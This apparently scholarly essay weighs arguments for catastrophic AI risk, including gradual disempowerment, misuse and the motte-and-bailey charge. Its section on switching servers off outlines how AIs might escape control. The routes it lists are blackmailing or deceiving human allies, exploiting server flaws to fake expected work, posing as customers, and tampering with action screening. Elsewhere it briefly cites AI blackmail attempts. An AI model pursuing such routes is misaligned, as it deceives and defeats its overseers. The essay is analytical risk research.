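A large AI workforce may still get little done if its members have to wait for experiments, machines or one another. Amodei finds it implausible that these limits would leave better-than-human intelligence with almost nothing to add, and expects the effect to vary widely between fields. In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Karnofsky likewise expects big jumps only on the "less bottlenecked fronts" of science and technology.

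The best estimates are for AI research. Anthropic has said that to double its overall rate of progress, AI would have to increase its employees' productivity by about ten times as much as it had observed, which implies a roughly 40-fold increase. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a 5-fold increase in the speed of labour would be enough. Suppose that the rate of progress is proportional to the speed of labour raised to a fixed power b. The 5-fold estimate then implies that b is about 0.43 (5ᵇ = 2), so labour that is 100 times as fast makes progress about 7 times as fast. The 40-fold estimate implies that b is about 0.19 (40ᵇ = 2), so the same labour makes progress only 2.4 times as fast.

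Both estimates concern the same researchers working faster. Adding more researchers probably helps less, because someone has to divide up the work and combine the results. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that this could slow progress even with millions of virtual researchers. Anthropic's experience so far fits with large but limited gains. METR studied the company from August to October 2026 and found that it was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, according to Globaia. METR attributed about 80% of that speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

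Some bottlenecks exist only because people want to stay in control. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. AIs trying to escape human control would willingly skip this review, but they would still have to wait for chips, laboratories and factories.

The objection seems strong against the idea of a virtual economy that overtakes the human one within months. It is weaker against the claim that AIs could take over, because they wouldn't need to speed up every kind of work to do that. Hacking, fraud and persuasion need little equipment, but weapons and robots need a lot. If the AIs had to rely on human helpers to build them, the authorities would have more time and more chances to notice.

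### Switching the servers off

AIs run on computers that people own, and people can turn those computers off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder. If everyone could see what the AIs were planning, people could shut down or attack the few places where most of the servers are. He therefore thinks that the AIs would behave well while they looked for somewhere safe, which he calls an "AI headquarters". He suggests several ways in which they might get one:

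- Human allies could buy property and rent servers for them. The AIs might recruit these people by deceiving or blackmailing them, or by honestly promising to treat them well after the takeover.
- The AIs could use security holes in a company's servers to fake the work that the company expects to see, while they used the machines for their own purposes.
- If they already operated drones and other weapons, they could defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

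Once the headquarters had enough weapons and allies, people might hesitate to attack it, just as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

Karnofsky also suggests that a huge population of AIs could hide in a relatively small space, perhaps underground. This is much less convincing for the population sizes his argument uses. The world's 15 million H100 equivalents need over 10 gigawatts of power, or roughly 670 watts per chip. That total is about twice what New York City consumes. If each chip ran ten copies at perfect efficiency, 300 million copies would need about 20 gigawatts. Even a million would need 67 megawatts, and several times that in practice. But ten thousand copies would fit in an ordinary commercial building, because they would need only about a thousand chips and, at perfect efficiency, less than a megawatt.

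His suggestion that the AIs could pass as paying customers is more plausible, because heavy electricity use at a data centre wouldn't look suspicious. But the AIs would have to keep deceiving the people who run the servers for a long time. At Anthropic, software or staff would have to miss a great deal, since the company screens every action its agents take on the platform before they carry it out. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, according to Soni, which is at least 21,000. That is encouraging evidence that a company can monitor a large number of agents. But it doesn't show how many harmful actions got through, and it would mean little if the AIs could tamper with the screening.

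People must also be willing to switch the systems off. A pause in training like OpenAI's after the attack on Hugging Face delays one company. If AIs did a quarter of the world's work, stopping them all would cause an economic crisis, and governments would probably want strong evidence before doing it.

A cautious society might instead allow only a few human-level AIs. Karnofsky replies that this would leave "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman. With so much unused computing power available, a single AI could break into some servers, make a few copies of itself, find human allies and earn the money to rent more. Limiting the number of AIs may therefore not be enough if anyone can still rent thousands of chips without being questioned. But this argument differs from the one about 300 million copies, because the first AI to escape would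 have no advantage in numbers and would have to get past its operators by skill alone.

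## The view that catastrophe needs no AI that seizes power

Carlsmith and Karnofsky both make their cases without the concept of superintelligence, but they still assume AIs that seek power and take it. Other writers drop that premise too, so in their accounts no AI has to plan a takeover or deceive anyone. People lose control of the future through choices that look sensible at the time, as when a company replaces its managers with software because its competitors have done so.

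Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects, and she thinks the usual arguments about superintelligence assume this kind. An accumulative catastrophe grows out of smaller harms, the kind usually discussed as AI ethics, which together pass a critical threshold.

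Jedlička's (2026) main scenario in *Why do we need social singularity?* combines manipulation, weaker digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. In this scenario, these harms slowly wear down society's ability to recover from shocks, until one shock causes an irreversible collapse. This requires the harms to make one another worse. For example, a cyberattack on the banks does more damage if people have stopped believing official announcements.

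### Optimising for what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a more specific mechanism. He wrote that catastrophe probably won't come from a malicious AI taking its creators by surprise. The first of his two scenarios starts from the difference between goals that can be pursued by trial and error and goals that can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work, but that method can't help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can score the answer soon afterwards.

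Machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between our progress on those goals and on ones that are hard to measure. Suppose a city uses AI to reduce reported crime. At first the AI might recommend better patrols, which reduce actual crime too. Once those gains run out, the easiest way to improve the figures may be to discourage victims from reporting crimes. People would look for better measures, but those would also stop matching what they care about. Over time, Christiano thinks, people's reasoning about the future would lose influence to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure.

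A simple model shows how far this argument goes. Suppose an option's measured score is M = V + G, where V is its real value and G comes from gaming the measure. If V and G vary independently along bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations v and g, the average real value of options that score M is

M × v² / (v² + g²)

If g is three times v, only a tenth of the measured gain is real. A more thorough search finds options with higher scores, and their real value still rises, but slowly. In this model, optimizing for a bad measure is wasteful but not ruinous. A catastrophe would happen only if the options that game the measure best also did serious damage and people could not change the measure.

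Christiano's second scenario does include power-seeking AI, because training accidentally produces systems that try to expand their own influence. The first scenario may also end in an AI takeover. In the comments under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman complained that the wording misled readers into thinking no robot armies would seize control. Christiano replied that when the only problem is specifying goals, people can probably build systems that avoid killing anyone, at least for a while. But he agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year later. He called the first scenario "misleading" because it describes the last period in which people could have prevented disaster, and that period might be short. The scenario is therefore better evidence about how people could lose control than about whether a catastrophe could happen without any AI taking over.

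### Harms that nobody intends

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify society-wide harms from AI by who is accountable for them. They first ask whether one unified group is responsible for creating the technology. If so, they ask whether the group expected the technology to have a major impact, whether it expected harm, and whether it intended harm. If not, they call the problem diffusion of responsibility. For example, in the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted in a way no company had planned and wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of the American stock market within minutes.

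Critch and Russell's story of a "production web" applies this to the whole economy. Companies first buy software that advises managers, and the managers find it can do nearly all their work. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any human job more cheaply. Living standards improve, and many people who lose their jobs get generous payments. Companies that keep human workers can't match their competitors' prices, so they automate or close.

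Automated companies then prefer to deal with one another because they negotiate faster. The crucial step comes when mining, construction, power, freight and manufacturing firms eventually supply one another with everything they need. A steel company that sells to carmakers depends indirectly on people who want cars, but if it sells only to firms that build machines for other automated firms, it no longer needs human customers. The companies still pursue profit, size and market share, which their software learned to do by imitating human executives, but achieving these goals no longer depends on pleasing people.

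In the story, the web gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and its facilities are too secure to shut down easily. The best ending is a shutdown followed by decades of hardship, and the worst is war or extinction.

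Critch and Russell's story doesn't begin with a scheming AI, and nobody in it wants power for its own sake. But the companies end up defending a great deal of power, and in the worst ending people still face an opponent with military strength.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to the economy, culture and the state. They observe that these systems give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that the systems have to serve people because they can't run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate the second reason because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on people in this way.

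In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because their work is useful. If AI does the work, companies have less reason to make what most people want. The early signs could be reassuring, because in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete.

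Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it usually disappeared too. AI systems that create ideas and pass them to one another would remove this safeguard.

Governments, too, depend on people for taxes, administration and defence. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live off oil revenue, which need their citizens less and so tend to be less responsive to them. Oil-rich Norway is a stable democracy, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. Even a dictator with oil needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. If machines replaced them, protest and revolt would lose much of their force.

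Kulveit and colleagues argue that one system may not be able to correct another. For instance, a government could tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Owning shares in AI companies may not preserve people's power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who notes that the English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

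The result could be relative or absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence over what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, many of which are flourishing artistically but have little influence over the states around them. In the absolute form, people struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials.

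### Whether people would notice and correct the harm

The main objection to these accounts is Carlsmith's point that people can more easily notice and correct harm from systems that don't seek power. The flash crash fits this view, since people reversed the damage. The ordinary safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer should also work best on software that isn't trying to evade them.

Kulveit and colleagues and Critch and Russell reply that competition may prevent people from acting on what they notice. Let A be the amount of business done by automated firms and H the amount done by firms that keep people in charge. If they grow at annual rates a and h, then after t years

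A/H = (A₀/H₀) × ((1 + a) / (1 + h))ᵗ

Suppose automated firms start with 1% of the economy and grow by 13% a year, while human-run firms grow by 3%. The automated firms will have half the economy in about 50 years, even though the human-run firms never shrink. If the automated firms grow by 50% a year, they will have half in about 12 years. A government could remove their advantage with a tax, but only in its own country. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies would then be in the countries where people had lost the most influence, so they regard such limits mainly as stopgaps.

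This explains why one company or country can't stop the process alone, but not why all of them couldn't stop it together. Critch and Russell add that industries defend themselves politically. The fossil fuel and tobacco industries obstructed regulation for years, even though no AI was hiding the harm they caused. The resistance that Carlsmith expects from AIs could therefore come from people who profit from AI.

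Delay need not mean permanent failure, since governments did eventually restrict tobacco. With AI, though, people might lose the means to correct the problem while they are still arguing about it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in human skills that AI may soon replace, which would make it harder to go back to relying on people. A late correction may be difficult but possible as long as people still run the factories and the army.

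Jedlička thinks these accounts include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out social resistance. He objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues both describe societies sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition, which is not how people have usually responded to disruptive technology. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. He also thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

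The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't coordinate to stop the process. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and that AI could help governments prevent protests. They describe how each source of resistance might fail, but they don't estimate how likely it is that all of them would fail. Their argument makes gradual disempowerment plausible, but Jedlička gives a good reason not to treat it as the default.

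In the discussion with Christiano, Shulman doubted that society would stay in the middle of such a process for long. He expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to improve alignment and undo harms such as manipulative social media. If they had lost the power to undo those harms, he expected them to go on to lose nearly all control. He allowed for a mixed outcome in which AI systems take over some countries while people keep control of others. If he is right, the outcome depends on whether people can still reverse course when they recognise the problem, however slowly it began.

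### How bad the outcomes are and how capable the AI must be

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintended risk involving many agents, and lists the AI's competence as "variable". That suggests fairly weak systems might be enough to cause it. But in the paper's example, AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford to survive, which would require AI that can do most of their jobs.

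*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) says that no single transformative advance is necessary, but it also assumes that machines become more competitive than people in "almost all societal functions", including decision-making, art and companionship. Such machines would have abilities at least as broad as those of human-level AI, and the production web also needs capable robots. These accounts don't require AI to arrive suddenly or act as a single agent, but they keep nearly all of the generality in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

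On this view, catastrophe depends less on AI reaching a superintelligent level. A machine that does slightly worse work than a person for a hundredth of the price can still be more competitive, so an economy could replace most people with AI that is nowhere near superintelligent. The more extreme outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe require more capable AI, because they involve laws, markets and culture that people can no longer understand.

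Readers disagree about how capable the AI is in Christiano's first scenario. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* takes the scenario to involve special-purpose AI and doubts that it is likely enough to worry about. Clarke's summary of the post describes many agentic systems that gradually become more intelligent and more general. Christiano's comments support Clarke's reading, since he expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the "singularity", when technological progress becomes extremely fast.

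Kasirzadeh's account relies on the weakest assumptions. Many of the harms she lists already exist in a milder form, and none requires an AI that can replace most workers. But her account also makes it hardest to show that the result would be an existential catastrophe. If the AI systems collapse along with society, no AI will be left in control to stop the survivors from rebuilding. She calls the collapse irreversible, but that claim needs a separate argument, such as that the climate would be permanently damaged or that too few people would survive.

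It is easier to see how gradual disempowerment could become permanent, because the institutions that exclude people keep working, so it could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone lived comfortably. Extinction requires a further step, in which those institutions take resources that people need to live. Critch and Russell's categories don't explicitly consider omnicide, the killing of everyone, as *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Critch has since estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually gives up control to AGI and dies out as a result, on top of other risks. He thinks the handover will most probably happen in the 2030s. The 50% estimate assumes AGI, and he gives it as a personal belief.

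Christiano treats catastrophe as a matter of degree. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that he often thinks in terms of the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost, and guessed that a failure to align AI might make the future 10% or 20% worse. By that measure, a world in which people keep half of their influence is half as bad as one in which they lose all of it, though it may not count as an existential catastrophe in the usual sense.

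### Deliberate misuse

Misuse also doesn't require an AI that seeks power, in this case because a person supplies the intention, the plan and the understanding of what power is for, and the AI only has to help. Qureshi (2026) notes in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that malicious people could use AI to design new biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks even if AI never automated much human labour. Carlsmith's objection is weaker here, because an attacker can hide what the AI is doing and keep trying after a failure.

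The direct evidence on biological misuse is limited. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of tasks.

The trial doesn't support the idea that these models turned beginners into competent biologists. But with so few successes, it could easily have missed a moderate effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6 points in favour of AI, which would nearly double the rate. The trial used models from mid-2025, and its result for novices can't be applied to trained scientists or government laboratories.

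In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Its finding of uplift is compatible with the earlier trial's result, since a skilled team may be able to use advice that a beginner can't.

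Misuse could therefore cause a catastrophe in the broad sense with much less capable AI than gradual disempowerment requires. Extinction would still be much harder to cause. Qureshi thinks the danger would grow if AI automated scientific research and people could build new weapons faster than defences against them, but that would again require very capable AI.

She also considers a group that uses AI to gain and keep unprecedented power. If its rule were permanent, nearly all of humanity would be disempowered, although humans would still be in charge. Small groups have always needed the cooperation of many others to rule. To rule without it, this group would need AI that could replace the soldiers, police officers and officials who might refuse to obey. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar assumption about the state.

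## Whether the modest versions are a motte and bailey

Carlsmith, Karnofsky, and Kulveit and colleagues all argue that AI is worth fearing without assuming a single mind far beyond the human level. Sceptics may find this suspiciously convenient, because for years the best-known warnings were about a superintelligence that would probably kill everyone. If people who repeat those warnings answer criticism by saying only that capable AI could be dangerous, and then go back to predicting extinction, they are treating two claims as one, which philosophers call a motte and bailey.

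### Shackel's castle

Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, took the name "motte and bailey" from a type of medieval castle. The bailey is pleasant land protected only by a ditch. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, dark and damp but very hard to capture. The defenders live in the bailey, retreat to the motte when attackers come in force, and return once the attackers give up. In an argument, the bailey is a bold claim that someone wants to make, and the motte is a modest one that is easy to defend.

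A single ambiguous sentence can serve as both motte and bailey. "Reality is socially constructed" is true if it means that culture affects whether people see a bluish green as blue or green, but startling if it means that there is no world independent of people. The color example comes from *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), a Slate Star Codex post by Scott Alexander, who helped popularize the term "motte and bailey".

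Shackel also showed how redefining a word can produce the same effect. Michel Foucault defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel replaced the word with that definition throughout a passage by Foucault, exciting claims about the politics of truth became ordinary remarks about institutions.

Shackel thought the diagnosis "invariably fatal", because it shows that a doctrine has survived only through systematic switching. *a motte and bailey ambiguity* (2016), a blog post, objects that obscurities in his account complicate such strong claims. The caution seems right, since it proves very little to find both a bold and a modest claim in someone's writing. If B is the bold claim, M the modest one, and B implies M, then

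P(M) ≥ P(B)

so anyone who believes B should also believe M, and may go on believing M after giving up B. Suppose a man predicts that a bridge will collapse this winter, and an engineer shows him that it won't. He can still reasonably say that the bridge is unsafe for lorries, provided that he stops demanding that the council close it tonight. If he keeps demanding closure, and points to small cracks whenever anybody asks why, he is using a motte and bailey.

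It is hard to establish whether he does this on purpose. Shackel himself later wrote on the blog Practical Ethics that it is difficult to convict people of intellectual wrongs. It is easier to check whether someone who gives up a premise also gives up the probabilities and policies that depended on it.

### The charge

Gross (2025), in *AI Doomerism in 1879*, pointed to a chapter by the novelist George Eliot in which one character hopes that machines will free people from drudgery. His friend replies that machines may come to repair and reproduce themselves and drive people out altogether. A commenter whom others call Matthew argued that if Eliot could foresee this worry in 1879, today's fear of AI can't really rest on the technical details of modern AI. He is apparently Matthew Barnett, one of the three critics who called MIRI's case unfalsifiable.

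Another reader objected that Leonardo da Vinci's belief in flying machines doesn't show that the Wright brothers lacked technical reasons for their confidence. In reply, the commenter separated two claims and called them a motte and bailey. He accepts the first, that advanced AI could be dangerous, which he thinks needs very little evidence and is equally true of aliens or large-scale human cloning. The second, that AI will more likely than not destroy humanity, is a claim he doesn't accept and thinks needs far more evidence. In his view, it is a mistake to count evidence for the first claim as evidence for the second.

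He imagined someone who would have put the risk at 5% on reasoning available in the nineteenth century, and who puts it at 95% after seeing modern AI. Bayes' rule shows how much the new evidence would have to do. With C for catastrophe and E for the evidence,

new odds of C = old odds of C × P(E|C) / P(E|not C)

A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1. To raise the probability from 5% to 95%, the evidence would have to be 361 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. To raise it to 50%, the evidence would have to be 19 times as likely. Evidence that is only twice as likely raises it to about 9.5%.

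A list in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a good test. It gives six kinds of misbehaviour as support for their theory that AIs have alien drives, including Claude's attempts at blackmail, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and models that drove users into delusion. Barnett and colleagues reply that all six are rare and recognisably human failings. The list is strong evidence that AI can do harm. But someone who expected AI to be troublesome and correctable would have predicted much the same incidents, so the list can't raise the probability of extinction very far. The case for extinction must therefore depend almost entirely on Yudkowsky and Soares's other arguments, such as the comparison with evolution. *The title is reasonable*, a post in defence of their book, denies that they made obvious reasoning mistakes, though it concedes that public campaigns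 have a bias towards sensationalism.

The charge is weaker against people who openly say their worry rests on a simple argument. One participant in the discussion of *AI Doomerism in 1879* found it compelling that building minds vastly smarter than ours seems dangerous, and said no technical fact about current systems had moved them more. Another thought conceptual arguments could reasonably raise a person's estimate of the risk above 5% but not above 50%, and that what we learn about real systems could then move it either way.

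A further reply was that technical progress can raise the total risk without making AI any more dangerous. If A is the arrival of AGI by some date, and all the risk comes from AGI, then

P(C) = P(A) × P(C|A)

Suppose P(C|A) stays at 40% while P(A) by 2040 rises from 25% to 75% because AI improves faster than people expected. Then the risk by 2040 rises from 10% to 30%. The commenter answered that an earlier date shouldn't change the probability for someone who always expected AGI to arrive eventually. That is correct for the risk over all time, but not for the risk by 2040, which is what many people are talking about.

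### How the case changed after 2014

The suspicion that people have retreated has some basis in history. Tom Adamczewski, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, traced the change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019). He wrote that Bostrom's 2014 book combined a focus on alignment, an assumption that AI would improve in a sudden jump, and the conclusion that existential catastrophe was likely. Adamczewski thought the jump was crucial. Without it, one system would have trouble gaining a decisive strategic advantage, developers could learn by trial and error, and a treacherous turn would be less likely, since weaker systems would presumably try to deceive people and fail.

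Christiano and Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, later dropped the jump but kept the focus on alignment. Others wrote about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that gradually erodes what people value, none of which depends on failed alignment. Adamczewski found these newer arguments generally less detailed than the old ones.

Garfinkel examined the classic arguments at length in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He had found them convincing at first, but came to think that they relied on fuzzy concepts such as "optimisation power" and on toy thought experiments. He also saw no clear reason to expect one system to make a massive leap. AI might instead become more general year by year, so that the first system able to do everything a person can would arrive in a world already full of very capable systems.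 By then, people would have seen smaller failures and had some time to respond, although he noted that long warning has not solved climate change.

He also objected to arguing from the range of possible designs. If an aeroplane has ten windows, each either open or closed, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations leave at least one open. Yet nobody expects to board a plane with an open window, because engineers don't choose combinations at random. Likewise, we can conclude little from the fact that most possible goals would be bad for people until we know how training selects among them.

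Garfinkel was more sympathetic to some of the newer arguments, but many of them consisted of "a couple of blog posts". He said that if the whole case rested on those, he wouldn't feel comfortable advocating millions of dollars of funding or large numbers of career changes, both of which were already happening. The motte-and-bailey charge is persuasive largely because he disagreed with much of the version that people had worked out in detail, and thought the more plausible version did not yet justify the resources going into it. He still wanted the field to grow, because it was neglected and he knew of no certain way to improve the long-term future.

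His complaint about blog posts is now out of date. Carlsmith's report, Karnofsky's arithmetic and *Gradual Disempowerment* all came later, and each sets out a newer argument at length. But the added detail didn't necessarily make the arguments persuasive. Garfinkel reviewed Carlsmith's report and still put the risk at 0.4%.

One possible explanation for the shift is that the old arguments failed, and people committed to the conclusion went looking for other premises. We would then expect the conclusion to stay the same while the premises changed, which isn't quite what Adamczewski found. Christiano and Grace seemed to leave open whether the harms they described would be existential, and the risks from war and misuse were rarely on that scale. The conclusions weakened along with the premises, as they should in an honest retreat. It is less clear that the funding and career advice changed to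 match.

Perhaps people changed their minds. Language models improved over several generations, and researchers could study each one before the next arrived. Anyone who had expected a sudden jump had good reason to become less confident, and those who did deserve credit.

Alternatively, perhaps only the argument's emphasis has changed. Carlsmith suggests in a footnote that its basic thrust has stayed the same. Muehlhauser and Bostrom support him to some extent, since in 2014 they already treated a rapid transition as increasing a risk that exists anyway. But if Adamczewski is right about how much of Bostrom's book depends on the jump, removing the jump changes more than the emphasis.

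A reader of Adamczewski's post suggested that perhaps nobody had changed their mind. Surely some people in 2010 thought misuse was the main danger, and by 2019 more of them counted as members of the community. Another reader had the impression that many people who worry about a sudden jump think it is less than 50% likely but still likely enough to prepare for. Those people never held the bold claim, so they can't have retreated from it. Adamczewski complained that it isn't always clear which arguments motivate which people, and without knowing that, nobody can tell how much each explanation contributes.

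### Superintelligence under another name

A modest argument would also be suspect if it reintroduced superintelligence as an unstated assumption. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he allows that intellect to be a collective.

Carlsmith's APS systems don't have to be superintelligent, though the ones he thinks could permanently disempower people would come close. This isn't a motte and bailey, because the 40% probability he gives the premise about permanent disempowerment already reflects doubt about whether AI will become that capable.

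The argument would become a motte and bailey if somebody changed the kind of system halfway through the calculation. A reader in 2026 who counts today's best agents as APS systems, and so sets the first two premises to 100%, gets a total of about 10%. But Carlsmith chose his other figures for the APS systems that might exist by 2070, many of them far stronger than today's. If the probability that systems barely above the threshold permanently disempower humanity is 5% instead of 40%, the total is about 1.2%. The reader therefore needs a further argument to combine the low threshold with the 40% figure.

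"Power-seeking" can change its meaning in a similar way. Barnett points out that a person who does an honest job is seeking power in the form of money. He thinks that gaining resources in this general sense is useful for almost any goal, but that theft and violence are not. Someone could show that AIs would seek power in the harmless sense and then warn about the harmful one. Carlsmith partly guards against this by specifying that the power-seeking is unintended and causes more than $1 trillion in damage, but many shorter versions of the argument don't include such conditions.

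Karnofsky's argument is the clearest case of a modest version that still relies on superintelligence. None of the AI copies he describes is smarter than the best human in its field. But 300 million of them would be more than 140 times the workforce of the world's largest private employer, all with the skills of top experts. If they were well organised, they would vastly outperform any existing organisation in many domains, which is what Bostrom means by a collective superintelligence. The danger Karnofsky describes depends on the copies working together, and this assumption also makes them fit Bostrom's definition. So although his case needs no AI smarter than a human, it would be misleading to say that it needs no superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

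This helps critics less than it might seem. Narayanan and Kapoor object to ranking minds on a single scale of intelligence, which Karnofsky never does. He counts workers whose abilities are already familiar. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about power still applies, because people could refuse to give the copies access to what they need. Amodei's country of geniuses comes closer still to the definition of superintelligence, but he openly describes how capable each member would be.

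The accounts of gradual disempowerment can start with cheap AI well below what Bostrom calls superintelligence, and only their later stages seem to need something close to it. If the catastrophe is mass death and not extinction, deliberate misuse needs superintelligence least.

The bold version does worse on Shackel's substitution test than any of these. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of superintelligence nearly includes winning, so substituting it for the word makes the claim that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity almost a truism. The exciting claim is that AI companies are on course to build such a machine. Barnett complains that "superintelligence" covers everything from a hypothetical GPT-8 to a "Jupiter brain", a computer with the processing power of a planet-sized machine. An author can show that something like GPT-8 is coming soon and that something like a Jupiter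 brain would be unstoppable, and using the same word for both makes this look like one argument. The switch is easier to spot in modest versions that list the abilities they need.

### What the weaker claims can justify

Few of the people who made or reviewed the modest arguments assign a high probability to the catastrophe they describe. Of Carlsmith and his named reviewers, only Kokotajlo and Soares put the risk above 50%, and Soares openly defends the bold claim. The others believe that AI could be dangerous enough to take seriously, and they have no bolder claim to return to. Critch is an exception. He gives a 50% probability to gradual loss of control followed by extinction, but the published accounts of gradual disempowerment don't support a figure that precise.

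Policies can go beyond what a weak claim supports even when probabilities don't. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, r the fraction of the risk that a policy removes and K the policy's cost. Counting only these, the policy is worthwhile if

p × r × L > K

Suppose that a worldwide halt to advanced AI would halve the risk and cost a tenth as much as the catastrophe. The halt is worthwhile if p is above 20%, so it is easily justified at 90% but not at 5%. A research programme that removes only a twentieth of the risk, but costs a thousandth as much as the catastrophe, is worthwhile if p is above 2%.

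Someone with a p of 5% can still support a halt by arguing that L is enormous, for example because extinction would prevent all future generations. This argument is legitimate, but it depends on a view about the value of the future, which the person should state. Someone whose case for a halt requires a p of 90%, but who defends it by pointing out that AI could be dangerous, is using a motte and bailey, like the man who wants the bridge closed tonight.

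### One person or many

*Mottes and baileys in AI discourse*, a post by someone who shares MIRI's fears, treats this as a reasonable worry about policy. In its example, the motte is the book's thesis that anyone who builds superintelligence with current methods will kill everyone, which most versions of the charge treat as the bailey. The bailey is whatever further demands people might attach once others have agreed to the thesis. The post advises campaigners who propose a simple statement to be open about what else they want. It credits MIRI with doing this fairly consistently, for example by openly stating its alarming view that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres.

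A commenter defended a milder form of the tactic. He thought it was a good idea to put two messages side by side on television, one saying that many people the audience likes agree that nobody should build superintelligence, and the other saying that a rogue superintelligence might kill us all. He thought it would be wrong to state that all of those people accept the second message, but he wouldn't usually spend time explaining that some don't. Each message may be true, but viewers will probably conclude, wrongly, that all of those people accept both.

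A movement can benefit from a motte and bailey even if none of its members switches between claims. Yudkowsky holds the bold view and Christiano holds a more modest one, and it would be unfair to accuse either of retreating because the other disagrees. Shackel applied his term to whole bodies of belief as well as to single claims, so the charge can still make sense against a community. But then the critic has to show that people use the modest arguments to win support for the bold conclusion, not just that people make both.

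Even Yudkowsky's history doesn't fit the charge neatly. The commenter on *AI Doomerism in 1879* believed Yudkowsky had long warned of a significant risk, and began arguing mainly for a high probability only around the time deep learning emerged. Another participant disagreed, saying Yudkowsky had made the same points much earlier. If the commenter is right, Yudkowsky moved from the modest claim to the bold one and has kept making it despite heavy criticism.

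### The reverse charge

Critics can make the opposite mistake by refuting the boldest version and treating the modest ones as refuted too. An argument that extinction isn't 95% likely doesn't rule out a 10% chance, which would still be a very serious risk.

This complaint partly applies to Barnett and colleagues. They explain why they chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and they direct their conclusion at its "extreme thesis". But they also say that the most plausible future risks have direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattering users or gaming the measure of success. That leaves out the risks between a flattering chatbot and certain extinction. One reader of their essay pointed out that an AI doesn't need alien preferences to be dangerous, since a single human who became superintelligent might also bring disaster by pursuing selfish goals. The reader wished Barnett and colleagues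 had strengthened the argument before trying to refute it.

Some of what they say does count against the modest versions. They argue that AI will pass gradually through a large range between powerless agents and ones that could easily take over the world. Microsoft is in that range today, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer the world. If AI spends years there, developers can find and correct faults as engineers did with cars and planes. This directly answers Carlsmith, who fears that the corrections won't be good enough, and it doesn't depend on how bold his conclusion is.

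El Louadi separates observable risks, such as job losses and concentrated power, from speculative ones, such as a misaligned superintelligence. This partly protects him from the charge, because he takes seriously some of the harms that Kulveit and colleagues start from. But his evidence that AI has not improved itself explosively does not rebut Karnofsky's argument, which gets hundreds of millions of copies by reusing the computing power that trained the first system. Narayanan and Kapoor do better here, since they offer defences meant to work against AI at any level of capability.

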